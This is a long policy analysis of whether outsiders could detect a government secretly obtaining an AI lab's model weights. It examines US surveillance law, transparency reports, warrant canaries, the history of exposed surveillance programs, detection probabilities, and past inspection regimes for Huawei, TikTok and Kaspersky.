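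At a French Senate inquiry into public procurement on June 10, 2025, senators asked Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee under oath that US authorities would never receive French citizens' data without French approval. He could not, even for data in European data centers, as PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes the company's position that it provides the data if compelled. Carniaux also said that this had never happened, so his testimony is good evidence of what American law can require of Microsoft, but not evidence that French data has reached Washington. A French lab that stores its weights with Microsoft in Paris would be in the same position as the French state, and Section 702 might expose it further.

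### Does it help to move weights abroad?

In this example, the United States keeps its claim when the weights move to Abu Dhabi, because as long as someone in the United States can retrieve them, a US court can order that person's employer to do it. A raid becomes harder, since FBI agents can search an office in San Francisco but not a building in the UAE. US authorities would have to order the parent company or the cloud company to send the file, and local staff might refuse or local law might forbid it.

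The US government can also act on people outside the country. According to RUSI, the export controls that took two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026 formally barred only foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, wherever they were. A similar order could immediately cut the London researchers off from their own lab's weights, which would also leave British agencies with fewer people to ask for help.

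One government's laws can therefore obstruct another's demands. CCIA (2025), a technology industry group, quotes a warning that British surveillance reforms would leave companies caught between conflicting national laws. Under the British code of practice, ministers should consider foreign restrictions when they give notices to companies abroad, so an American ban on exporting the weights might stop a British demand. A lab could try to exploit this by ensuring that no single country can get a usable copy, for example by splitting the encryption key between countries. Merely storing the file in another country does not achieve this.

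To remove the American claim altogether, the lab would have to give up American ownership, management and cloud services, as well as any staff in the United States who could fetch the weights. It would then be a foreign lab under another government's authority, and any copy that American agencies had made before the move would still exist. A lab that only rents servers abroad adds a second host government without losing the first. If the United States had promised to keep the weights from other states, the move to Abu Dhabi would make that harder, and a verifier would also need assurances from the UAE.

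## Could an outsider tell that the government had obtained the weights?

Statutes show who could demand a lab's weights, but a verifier also needs to know whether anyone has obtained them. If it cannot see the internal records of the lab or the government, it has to rely on public sources: published law, official statements, company reports on government demands, and the press. Any of these might reveal access, but it is much harder to know what to conclude if none of them does.

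### Laws with secret interpretations

Agencies may act on a secret interpretation of a public statute. For example, Congress widened the definition of a Section 702 provider in 2024 in response to two court rulings. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence had published the rulings, but with redactions that hid what service they concerned.

According to Goitein (2026), who directs the Brennan Center's national security program, the administration asked for an overbroad definition so that the text would not reveal the type of provider it had in mind. A verifier who took the new wording literally would therefore misjudge how the government used it. In this case, the press still identified the service as a data center, and several senators who had read the original rulings said or implied the same during the debate.

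Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed a correction that would have made the secrecy more formal, but Congress did not pass it. His amendment, which Restore the Fourth's *Scope of FISA Sec 702 ECSP Provision Narrowed but Remains Classified* reproduces, would have limited the new wording to "the type of service at issue in the covered opinions". It cited those opinions by title, with the company's name and the case number blacked out. A company that received a directive would have got a summary of the services concerned, but the public would not. Goitein calls this a type of "secret law", although she would prefer it to the current definition.

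There is at least one other secret interpretation of Section 702. Senator Ron Wyden, who sits on the Intelligence Committee and has read it, said in *FISA*, an April 2026 speech to the Senate, that several administrations had relied on it and that it directly affects Americans' privacy. The Director of National Intelligence refused his request to publish it. The government's privacy oversight board discussed the matter only in a classified annex, according to his office's *Wyden Calls for Reforms to FISA Section 702*.

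Nothing in Wyden's description suggests that this interpretation concerns AI labs, but his warnings have been right before. In 2011 he said the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act in a way that would anger Americans. Two years later, leaked documents showed that the surveillance court had interpreted a provision for records "relevant" to an investigation as letting the government collect the phone records of nearly everyone in the country. A foreign lawyer studying that provision in 2011 would hardly have guessed this.

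### The unpublished order of March 2026

The surveillance court's order of March 17, 2026 is the legal basis for the Section 702 surveillance that has continued since the repeal. The Congressional Research Service notes that the government often publishes such orders in redacted form several months after the court issues them. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for this one to be published within 15 days, so that senators could read the opinion before voting on renewal, but the administration refused. In a June letter to other senators, Wyden (2026) said the opinion described serious abuses affecting Americans' rights, and directed them to a classified summary.

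Federal law requires the government to declassify the opinion within 180 days, according to *Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership*, released by Senator Ron Wyden's office. That period ended on September 13. On September 24, Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the opinion had not been published by the deadline. On November 24, EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, sued to obtain it.

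Even if the group wins, a verifier might not learn much. The court's opinion of September 2024 is public, but Goitein points out that six pages about alleged intentional violations are entirely redacted, as is the name of the agency involved. If an agreement relied on a state to publish its secret court orders by a fixed date, the state could miss the date, as the United States has done here.

### What American companies may report

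A company that receives a demand knows what the government asked for, so its own statements might seem more useful than the law. But American companies may publish only rough numbers about national security demands. Until 2014 the government classified even the totals. It relaxed this rule after Edward Snowden, a contractor for the NSA, leaked a large collection of secret documents in 2013, and Congress wrote the new rules into law in 2015. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, a company bound by a nondisclosure order can choose one of four formats:

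| Report | What it counts | Lowest band | Age of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a year | National security letters and FISA orders, by type, with some detail on the power used | 0–999 | FISA figures at least 180 days old |
| Twice a year | The same types, with less detail | 0–499 | FISA figures at least 180 days old |
| Twice a year | All demands together | 0–249 | Previous 180 days |
| Once a year | All demands together | 0–99 | At least one year old |

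The lowest band always starts at zero. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland*, the appeals judges Bress and VanDyke (2023) give the example of a company that has received one FISA order for the contents of messages, three for other data, and no national security letters. If it uses the second format, it reports 0–499 in all three categories and may not say that it received no letters. In the first two formats, the company must also leave out its first order concerning a new service for 540 days (about 18 months). OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 less than 540 days after it delivered the weights of o3 to Los Alamos.

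Twitter tried to publish more, and in April 2014 it sent the FBI a draft report with exact figures for the second half of 2013, including zeros where they applied. The FBI replied that the figures were classified. Twitter sued and lost its appeal in March 2023. The judges accepted that the company had a free speech interest in publishing, but found that exact figures would show foreign adversaries which communication channels to avoid. They relied partly on classified evidence that Twitter's lawyers were not allowed to see. A foreign verifier is one of the readers the government wants to keep these figures from.

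The statute allows the government and a company to agree on a different form of publication. The United States could therefore agree to let its labs publish exact figures without Congress changing the law. The government would still decide case by case what the verifier learned.

The AI labs follow the same rules. OpenAI's *Government requests for user data* reports 0–249 national security demands for July to December 2025, affecting 0–249 accounts. The bands do not apply to ordinary requests, and OpenAI gives exact numbers for these. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 146 requests for content, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. Anthropic also publishes a report on government requests, with a separate section on US national security requests.

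These reports count requests for user data, which does not include model weights. This is a more basic limitation than their wide bands. If the government obtained weights under a contract, through an early-access test or by an order under the Defense Production Act, the company could truthfully omit this from its report. OpenAI's delivery to Los Alamos, for example, would not belong in such a report. Exact figures would therefore help only a little. A verifier would need a statement covering every copy of the weights that left the lab, under any legal authority or none, and the lab could not give one if a transfer was classified.

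### Warrant canaries

Some companies have tried to get around nondisclosure orders with a "warrant canary", a regularly published statement that the company has never received a certain kind of secret demand. If the company receives one, it stops publishing the statement so that readers can infer why.

Warrant canaries rest on the theory that a government can order a company to keep quiet but cannot order it to lie. American courts have not settled whether it is right. The rule on reporting bands applies to companies already under a nondisclosure order, so a company that has never received a demand can apparently still say so. Other countries can ban such statements. In 2015 Australia made it a crime to reveal the existence or nonexistence of certain warrants for journalists' data, which rules out a canary for those warrants.

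A warrant canary has worked at least once. Riseup, a small American email provider for activists, failed to renew its canary in late 2016. In February 2017 it confirmed that it had received two sealed FBI warrants.

The meaning of a removed statement is often less clear. Apple stated in 2013 that it had never received an order under Section 215, the business-records power of the Patriot Act, and later reports omitted the sentence. Apple may have received an order, but the government had introduced its first rules for reporting orders in numerical bands in the meantime, and a careful lawyer might have removed the sentence for that reason alone.

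A lab with a popular chatbot will probably receive a secret demand for a user's data sooner or later, and a general canary would then disappear for a reason unrelated to the weights. The lab could make a more specific statement, such as that no government has a copy of its latest model's weights. The removal of this statement would be easier to interpret, but a court might also be more likely to treat it as an illegal disclosure. OpenAI could not have made such a statement about o3 after May 2025, even though the transfer to Los Alamos was voluntary and partly public.

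A canary also works only if the people who write it know about the access. If an intelligence service recruits an engineer or breaks into the servers, the lab's managers will go on publishing the statement in good faith. The same would happen in China if the government used the provisions on cooperative individuals and covert surveillance, and in the United States if agents secretly searched an employee's laptop.

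### Silence from Chinese labs

Chinese law requires companies to keep intelligence work secret, and no Chinese rule obliges anyone to publish even a rough count of government demands. Cory found that none of the major Chinese platforms operating in Southeast Asia publish reports on government requests, although American companies of similar size do. He says the American reports are imperfect but create a public record that others can check. A verifier learns practically nothing from a Chinese lab's silence about government access, because the lab would stay silent whether or not the government had obtained the weights.

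The two countries' company reports differ little on model weights, since the American reports do not cover weights either. Other American institutions matter more. Anthropic could sue the Pentagon and win a public judgment, senators can warn that a secret exists even if they cannot describe it, and newspapers can print leaked documents with little risk of prosecution. Beijing can suppress all of these. A verifier therefore has a better chance of learning about hidden access in the United States than in China, and silence from the United States is somewhat stronger evidence that the government has no access. The verifier should not treat the larger number of known American scandals as proof that American agencies do more in secret.

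### How earlier programs came to light

Intelligence services have obtained companies' secret cooperation before, and some of those arrangements later became public. Five well-known cases give an idea of how long this can take:

| Program | Began | Exposed | Source of exposure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US warrantless wiretapping | October 2001 | December 2005 | New York Times, from officials | 4 years |
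| US bulk telephone records | October 2001 | June 2013 | The Guardian, from Snowden's documents | Nearly 12 years |
| PRISM | September 2007 | June 2013 | Washington Post and The Guardian, from Snowden's documents | Nearly 6 years |
| Yahoo email scanning | Spring 2015 | October 2016 | Reuters, from former employees and another person | About 18 months |
| Crypto AG | 1970 | February 2020 | Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF, from a leaked CIA history | Nearly 50 years |

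President George W. Bush authorized the warrantless wiretapping after the attacks of September 11, 2001, as part of a group of secret programs code-named Stellar Wind. The NSA collected the contents of communications between suspected foreign terrorists and people in the United States without the court orders that FISA required. Goitein calls this a clear violation of the law. A foreign verifier who read FISA in 2003 would have concluded that the program could not exist.

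The collection of telephone records began under the same authority. From 2006 the surveillance court approved it in secret, after hearing only the government's side. After the program became public, three ordinary federal courts found it unlawful.

USA Today had described the phone records database in May 2006, but its report did not settle the matter. Two of the telephone companies it named denied taking part, and the newspaper later said it could not confirm that they had contracts with the NSA. Officials also issued misleading denials. In March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly". Snowden's documents appeared less than three months later.

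Under PRISM, the government gives American internet companies identifiers such as email addresses, and the companies hand over the messages sent to or from them. This is the part of Section 702 that a chatbot company would be most likely to encounter. When newspapers revealed the program, several companies said that they had never heard of PRISM and that they gave the government no direct access to their servers. They may have been telling the truth about never having heard of PRISM, because the name was internal to the government. A lab asked about a program by name could likewise answer a verifier truthfully without revealing whether it takes part.

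Yahoo secretly built software that searched all customers' incoming email for information specified by US intelligence officials. Reuters reported that the company's security team had not been told, found the software within weeks, and at first thought hackers had installed it. A lab's security staff might also notice an unexplained copy of the weights. But the public did not learn about Yahoo's program for more than another year. Yahoo then called the Reuters report misleading and said that the scanning it described "does not exist on our systems", which left open whether it had existed earlier.

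Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought it in 1970 and had it rig many of the machines so the two agencies could read customers' messages. The Baltimore Sun reported in 1995 that the NSA had rigged Crypto AG machines. The company denied it, and many governments remained customers. Those customers had strong reasons to check the machines and employed specialists who could have done so.

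Insiders or leaked documents exposed all five programs. No inspector, transparency report or canary revealed any of them, although only the Yahoo program began after companies could publish the banded reports. None became public within a year of starting, which is a long time compared with how long an AI model stays among the leading ones.

Outsiders can find out much sooner if the company resists, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed. Newspapers also reported Britain's secret notice to Apple within weeks.

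This list leaves out programs that are still secret, however long they have been running, so the typical delay before exposure is probably longer than the table suggests. Nobody can calculate from the list what share of secret programs eventually become public, because the total is unknown. The share would be 83 percent if there were six such programs and 10 percent if there were 50.

The five programs were also large and lasted for years, which gave many people the opportunity to reveal them. The effect of size is easy to illustrate. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. If n people know it, the chance that at least one of them talks is

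1 − 0.999ⁿ.

With 1,000 people, this comes to 63 percent a year, but with 20 it is only 2 percent. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but the comparison matters because 20 people could easily be enough to copy a lab's weights and run the model on a small cluster.

### What is it worth to find nothing?

A verifier that looks for all these signs and finds none should become somewhat less suspicious, and how much less can be calculated. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the host government has the weights, and let d be the probability that the search would detect the access if there were any. Assume for simplicity that the search never produces a false alarm.

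The verifier can find nothing in two ways. Either the government has the weights and the search missed it, which has probability p(1 − d), or the government does not have them, which has probability 1 − p. Together these add up to 1 − pd. The probability that the government has the weights, given that the search found nothing, is therefore

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If governments have obtained the weights of 50 out of 100 labs, a search that detects 20% of such cases will find ten and miss 40. It will find nothing at 90 labs, including those 40, so finding nothing at a lab lowers the probability that the government has its weights only from 0.5 to 40/90, or 0.44. A search that detects 90% of cases will miss five, which lowers the probability to 5/55, or 0.09.

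| Probability before the search (p) | After finding nothing, d = 0.2 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

After a weak search, the verifier's conclusion depends almost entirely on what it believed beforehand. Two states that start with different suspicions about the same lab will still disagree, even if the search finds nothing. To lower its estimated probability that the government has the weights from 50 percent to 5 percent after a clean search, a verifier needs a search that would detect access about 95 percent of the time.

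The assumption that there are no false alarms makes the search look more reliable than it is. In practice, a canary may disappear because a lawyer was cautious, and a newspaper may report a program that it cannot confirm. If the verifier ignores these ambiguous signs, d falls, but if it takes them all seriously, it will sometimes accuse an innocent state.

### Why the chance of detection is low and uncertain

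A handover of weights is harder to detect than most of the programs in the table. It can take only minutes, it involves few people, and the law may forbid all of them to talk about it. The host government also knows which signs the verifier watches for and can avoid them, for example by making an informal request.

The government's use of the model may not reveal that it has the weights either. An agency with a copy may produce better analysis or find more software flaws than before, but so may an agency that pays for ordinary access to the same model. American agencies buy AI services openly, so their use of a lab's model is almost no evidence that they hold its weights.

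Even official overseers with far more access than a foreign verifier can miss things, because the right to inspect records does not help if nobody made a record. Goitein describes a tool that FBI agents used in 2024 to search data collected under Section 702. The system did not record each use, so the Justice Department's own reviewers could not establish how many searches agents had made or whether those searches followed the rules.

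It is also hard to estimate how low d is. To estimate it from history, a verifier would need to know how many handovers nobody detected, which by definition it does not. It could agree with the host on a test in which the lab secretly gives an agency a file of random numbers and the verifier tries to detect the transfer. But that would measure d only for the route the lab and the agency chose for the test, and a host that wanted to hide a real transfer would choose a different route.

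A verifier may be able to say only that d, the probability that it would detect the government obtaining the weights if this had happened, is between 0.05 and 0.5. If the verifier initially put the probability that the government had obtained them at 0.5, finding nothing would lower that to between 0.33 and 0.49. Reporting a single precise number would be misleading.

### Do weak signs add up?

One could reply that a verifier can combine several signs. It might have five, each with a 20 percent chance of revealing access: the lab's public statements, its canary, the host's official declarations, hints from legislators, and the press. If these chances are independent, the probability that all five miss the access is 0.8^5, or about 0.33. The combined d is then 0.67, and finding nothing lowers the probability that the government has access from 0.5 to 0.25. With ten such signs, it would fall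 to about 0.1, so signs that are weak individually would together provide useful evidence.

But the signs are not independent, because the same secrecy can suppress several of them at once. A single nondisclosure order prevents the lab from reporting the demand and its engineers from talking about it. A decision to classify the transfer binds both the officials who make declarations and the legislators who hear about it. If nobody at the lab knows about the transfer, its reports and its canary both fail. Exposures also tend to come together. Snowden's documents revealed the telephone records program and PRISM within about a day of each other, so those two rows of the table come from one leak.

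If there is a 70 percent chance that secrecy suppresses every sign, the chance of detection, d, cannot exceed 0.3, however many signs the verifier watches for. If the verifier initially put the probability that the government had obtained the weights at 0.5, finding nothing cannot lower it below 0.41. Watching for another sign of the same type would make hardly any difference.

The reply is still partly right, because secrecy seldom binds everyone equally. Officials spoke to the New York Times about the wiretapping despite the law, and a former employee who has moved abroad may feel freer to talk than one who still works at the lab. A verifier gains little from adding signs that all depend on the same nondisclosure order, and gains most from adding signs that the host's secrecy orders do not control, such as the records of a foreign cloud company or the testimony of people whom an agreement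 protects.

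## What happened when governments tried to check foreign companies' independence?

A verifier that learns little from outside can ask for access. Governments have tried this with foreign technology companies to find out whether a phone network supplier or a holder of personal data was acting for its home state. In Britain, engineers with high-level security clearance examined Huawei's equipment for a decade. The United States considered and rejected inspection arrangements for TikTok and the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. European judges and regulators assessed American and Chinese surveillance law to decide whether companies could send Europeans' data to those countries. The officials in these cases faced much the same question about state access as a treaty inspector would, often with more cooperation from the company than an inspector could count on, although none of the cases concerned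 model weights.

### Huawei's equipment in Britain

In November 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation center in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an arrangement with the British government. The center belonged to Huawei and worked within a budget agreed with the company, but its permanent staff needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, approved the list of products it examined. From 2014 an oversight board of officials, telecoms executives and a senior Huawei manager reported on the center's work every year. In 2020 the center had 39 staff and produced 30 reports, mostly on individual products, according to the board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*.

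The board also had to establish that Huawei was not influencing its own inspectors. The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the center's independence every year. For 2020 it found only minor lapses. For example, Huawei had delivered six of nine requested pieces of hardware late, and the letter giving the center's director his powers had expired for a time. The board concluded that the center's independence was robust. The auditors checked budgets, hiring and reporting, but not who could enter the building or log in to its computers.

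It was also unclear whether the source code that Huawei showed the engineers was the code running in British networks. Engineers can check this by compiling the source code and comparing the result with the software on the equipment. Without this comparison, a clean review of the source code is weak evidence about the product. In 2020 Huawei provided code that met the NCSC's standard for eight versions of its products. It promised to do the same for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020, ten years after the center opened.

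The board's confidence fell as the engineers learned more. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the board found that the center had provided assurance that any national security risks were "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, which covers 2017–18, the board offered "only limited assurance", and it used the same wording in the next reports.

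The main reason was bad engineering. Many of Huawei's circuit boards used an old operating system that its manufacturer was about to stop supporting. In 2019 the center found critical flaws in fixed-line equipment, which the board attributed to "particularly poor code quality". Huawei repaired those flaws in 2020, but the board saw no overall improvement in the company's software that year.

According to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), a law firm's summary of the board's report that year, the board did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Some newspapers wrote that it had ruled interference out, which is a stronger claim. Engineers can often tell that code is careless, but a deliberate flaw can look like a careless one, and a foreign intelligence service can exploit either. The center examined products sold in Britain, not the files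 at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen, so it could not have discovered whether Huawei had given the Chinese government technical documents or customer data from there.

In January 2020 the British government decided that operators could keep using equipment from high-risk suppliers under certain conditions, which for Huawei included the center's continued work. In May the United States tightened its export rules to restrict Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. On July 14 the British government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by 2027, and it made this legally binding in 2022. According to the board's 2021 report, the NCSC feared that the American rules would prevent it and the center from providing enough assurance about some products, presumably because Huawei would have had to redesign them with unfamiliar parts.

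Britain reversed its policy on Huawei within six months because American sanctions had made future inspections less reliable. Neither the known quality of Huawei's code nor Chinese intelligence law had changed much in that time.

### TikTok's proposed agreement with Washington

TikTok has about 170 million monthly users in the United States, and its parent company, ByteDance, is based in China. In August 2020 a committee of US agencies that reviews foreign investments concluded that TikTok could not sufficiently reduce the risk to national security, and President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell the American business. The Biden administration put the court case over that order on hold and negotiated with the company instead. The D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024), a ruling by a federal appeals court, describes TikTok's final offer of August 2022:

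- A separate American subsidiary would run the platform in the United States, and the government would approve its senior managers.
- ByteDance could see personal data about American users only under special procedures, though some other data could still go to it.
- Oracle, an American cloud company, would store the data and inspect the source code, including the recommendation engine that chooses which videos people see.
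- The government could order TikTok to shut down in the United States in certain circumstances, for instance if the company used code that Oracle had not reviewed.

The government rejected this proposal partly because ByteDance's executives would still have directed the American business and ByteDance would still have developed the code. Officials also said that they lacked the visibility and resources to check whether the company was keeping its promises. After long technical discussions with Oracle, they doubted that Oracle's review would be adequate. Even "assuming every line of Source Code could be monitored and verified", they thought that the Chinese government could exert influence through the platform's commercial features. They also predicted that the American subsidiary's staff would not resist Chinese demands passed on by ByteDance, even if they knew where the demands came from.

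TikTok replied that Oracle could use standard industry methods and finish a first review in 180 days. TikTok also called the shutdown power unprecedented for an agreement of this type and dismissed the concerns about data as speculative. It had already voluntarily adopted some of the measures and moved the American platform to Oracle's cloud.

In April 2024, Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban. The company challenged the law, but the appeals court upheld it on December 6, 2024. The judges accepted that the proposed agreement would have reduced the risk somewhat. They deferred to the government's judgment about Oracle's review, so they never decided whether the monitoring would have worked.

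The government acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw. It did have information that ByteDance and TikTok had censored content in other countries in response to Chinese demands. The judges noted that TikTok never squarely denied manipulating content at China's direction. They wrote that the lack of American examples might mean that there were none or that the government could not monitor TikTok well enough to find them. TikTok could hardly rebut this, because the lack of evidence against it counted for little. Lawfare, a legal news site, reported that much of the government's other evidence was classified and unavailable to the company's lawyers. The judges said that the public record was enough.

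On January 17, 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law because of the risk to Americans' data, without relying on the argument about manipulation. After returning to office, Trump postponed enforcement for a year. In January 2026, a new joint venture took over TikTok's American user data and recommendation engine. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each hold 15 percent, and ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just below the law's limit. Oracle still stores the data and checks compliance, much as TikTok had proposed in 2022, so the main change is who owns the business.

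### Kaspersky's offers of inspection

Kaspersky went further than most companies in inviting outsiders to check its products. Antivirus software needs access to nearly everything on a computer and frequently downloads new instructions from its maker. In 2018 Kaspersky announced it would move customer data to Switzerland, where an independent organization would supervise access and keep logs, as Fortune (2018) reported. The company completed the move for American and European customers about two years later.

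Kaspersky also opened what it calls transparency centers and lists 13 of them, from Bogotá to Tokyo. Visitors can read the source code, software updates and virus detection rules. They can also compile the code and compare it with the product on sale. Huawei took ten years to offer this in Britain for all its new network products. But Kaspersky does not admit intelligence or law enforcement agencies that can carry out cyberattacks. It has good reason to refuse them, since they might use what they learned to attack its customers, but they may also be the best at recognizing a hidden backdoor.

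In August 2021 the US Justice Department asked the Commerce Department to review Kaspersky. Commerce subpoenaed documents, held several meetings, and showed the company its initial findings in October 2023. In June 2024 the US Department of Commerce's *Final Determination* (2024) banned sales of Kaspersky's antivirus and security software to Americans. The company had to stop updating its existing customers' software by September 29.

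The ban rested on three arguments:

1. Kaspersky is subject to Russian jurisdiction. Russian law obliges companies to cooperate with the Federal Security Service (FSB), and Kaspersky did not dispute that this applied to it.
2. Its software can collect sensitive data from customers' computers.
3. Its engineers could install malicious software, or leave selected customers unprotected by delaying their updates.

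The Department knew that North American users' data was in Switzerland, but it was still concerned because employees in Russia could log in to the systems. Kaspersky said that staff in Russia saw only data that the company could not attribute to individuals. The Department answered that Kaspersky's leaders could change its internal policies whenever they liked.

Kaspersky had offered stricter checks. *A shield of trust*, which the company published a month after the decision, describes a reviewer who would report to a local regulator and examine updates in real time. In the strictest version, no update could reach customers without the reviewer's signature. Kaspersky says the Department "simply ignored" the proposal. In its Federal Register notice (2024), the Department states that it considered all the proposed measures, separately and together, but its detailed reply is in a confidential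 appendix.

The public part of the notice gives one persuasive reason such checks might fail. A reviewer who inspects every update can stop a malicious one, but may not notice if Kaspersky withholds protection against a particular virus. Kaspersky could also tell the FSB which computers run vulnerable software, and the updates would not reveal it. Similarly, an AI lab could pass every inspection of its servers while an engineer described its security system to an intelligence officer in person.

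The notice mentions no case of Kaspersky giving American customers' data to the Russian government. It repeatedly describes what Russia "could" do. The Department did not have to prove that anything had happened, because the rules let it act on an unacceptable risk.

### European judgments on American surveillance

Under EU data protection law, companies may send personal data abroad only if it will have protection "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU. The European Commission can declare that a country meets this standard, and companies can then send data there without assessing its laws themselves. The Commission has made three such declarations for the United States. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled the first in 2015 and the second in July 2020, after complaints by the Austrian privacy activist Max Schrems.

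In the 2020 ruling, known as *Schrems II*, the judges examined what American law allowed, above all Section 702. They found that it did not limit surveillance of foreigners to what was necessary and gave Europeans no effective way to challenge it in court. An ombudsperson handled their complaints but could not issue binding decisions to intelligence agencies. The judges could establish without inspectors that American agencies were obtaining data from companies, because Snowden's documents had revealed PRISM in 2013 and the US government had since acknowledged it.

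President Biden responded in 2022 with an executive order that restricts surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate. It also created a Data Protection Review Court within the executive branch to hear Europeans' complaints. If a complaint succeeds, the court can order an agency to delete data, but the complainant never learns whether an agency had collected any. The Commission approved the third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, on July 10, 2023.

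Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. He argued that the Review Court was not independent and that the agencies could still collect data in bulk. The General Court dismissed his case on September 3, 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU court dismisses challenge to US data privacy framework in Latombe case*. *Framework Intact, For Now* (2025), a briefing by the law firm King & Spalding, reports that the court was satisfied that the Review Court could examine surveillance afterwards. Latombe appealed that October.

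Critics objected to two parts of the ruling. *EU-US Data Transfers*, by Schrems's organization noyb, pointed out that only an executive order guarantees the Review Court's independence, so a president can withdraw the guarantee. EU Law Analysis (2025), a legal blog, noted that the judges assessed American law as it stood in 2023, under the previous administration, whereas the Court of Justice had earlier looked at the situation at the time of the case. A verifier's findings about a host government's laws could similarly become outdated, since those laws may change after the assessment.

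The repeal of Section 702 in June 2026 changes little for now, because the collection criticized in *Schrems II* can continue under existing directives until about March 2027. It also does not undermine the Latombe ruling on its own terms, since that ruling concerned the law as it stood in 2023. If Congress lets the program end, it will remove one of the main European objections, although agencies could still get individual court orders and collect data outside the United States. If the President instead replaced Section 702 with an executive order, Europeans might have more reason to worry, because he could change the rules without Congress. The Commission can suspend or repeal the framework if it decides American law no longer protects Europeans' data.

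### The Irish inquiry into TikTok

The Commission has made no such declaration for China, so a company that sends data there has to show that the data will be safe. TikTok failed to show this in Ireland, which regulates the company on behalf of the EU. Employees in China could log in to servers elsewhere and see European users' data, which counts as a transfer to China. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2025) opened an inquiry in September 2021 and fined TikTok €530 million on May 2, 2025. It also ordered the company to stop the transfers unless it complied with EU law within six months.

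The regulator said TikTok had failed to "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" that the data had equivalent protection. Much of the regulator's case came from TikTok's own lawyers, whose assessment of Chinese law identified several statutes that differed materially from European standards, including the National Intelligence Law. TikTok argued that these laws did not apply when its staff viewed data stored outside China. The regulator did not find that Chinese authorities had obtained any European user's data, and in its announcement it referred only to "potential access".

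During the inquiry, TikTok assured the regulator that it did not store European users' data in China. In February 2025 it discovered that it had stored a limited amount there, and it told the regulator in April. By then the regulator had already sent its draft decision to its European counterparts, on February 21. The regulator had legal powers over the company and more than three years to investigate, but it learned of the mistake only because TikTok reported it. If TikTok did not know where its own data was, an AI lab could give a verifier an honest but incorrect account of where its weights are.

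TikTok appealed and asked the Irish courts to suspend the order in the meantime. In the Irish High Court's *2025 IEHC 619* (2025), the company argued that compliance would cost billions of euros, most of which it could not recover even if it won. The regulator replied that the transfers put the rights of 159 million monthly users at risk. The court let the transfers continue because it thought the risk to users was limited and temporary. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the Supreme Court agreed on April 30, 2026. Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision*, a law firm's commentary, discusses a further High Court judgment from later in 2026. TikTok admitted the storage error, so that fact does not depend on the appeal.

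### Did inspection ever settle the question?

| Case | What officials or judges examined | What they found about state access | What decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei in Britain | Code and equipment, for ten years | Defects that they did not attribute to the state | Doubt about future inspections after US sanctions |
| TikTok in the United States | A proposed agreement, for about two years | Censorship in other countries; no specific intelligence of manipulation in the US | Chinese influence over the owner, and lack of trust |
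| Kaspersky in the United States | Company documents and offers of inspection, for nearly three years | No case in the published finding | Russian jurisdiction over the company |
| EU data in the United States | Surveillance law and complaint procedures | Access already known from leaks | Whether the law limited access and offered a remedy |
| TikTok in Ireland | Data transfers and the company's legal assessment, for over three years | "Potential access" only | The company's failure to prove adequate protection |

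No inspection established whether a foreign government had obtained data from the company it examined. Britain came closest, since its engineers said they did not think the Chinese state had caused the flaws they found. That judgment did not cover what Huawei did in China, and the company still lost its business in British 5G networks.

In most of these cases, governments gave more weight to legal exposure than to evidence of access. The US government banned Kaspersky's software without publishing an example of Russian misuse. Europe knew that American agencies had obtained data from American companies, but eventually allowed transfers again because it accepted the new rules on how the agencies could obtain it. This approach makes sense for judging a legal system and how far to trust the government behind it, but much less sense for establishing whether a government has a particular file.

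The burden of proof also mattered. In Ireland, TikTok had to show that the data was protected, and could not. In the Latombe case, the Commission had already approved American law, so the challenger had to show that the approval was wrong, and he failed. In the American TikTok case, the appeals court assumed that the government had to justify the law under a strict constitutional test. The government still won, partly because the judges deferred heavily to its assessment of the risk and did not require concrete evidence of manipulation in the United States. When direct evidence cannot settle a question, the result may depend on who has to prove the point and how much proof is enough. An agreement's rules on proof could therefore affect a dispute about model weights more than the inspectors' skill does.

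### Were these really decisions about verification?

The companies had a different explanation. Kaspersky (2024) blamed the "geopolitical climate and theoretical concerns", and in *A shield of trust* it complained of digital protectionism. TikTok told the appeals court that Congress wanted to ban it because of its content. If the companies were right, no inspection would have changed the result, so the cases provide little evidence about what inspection can achieve.

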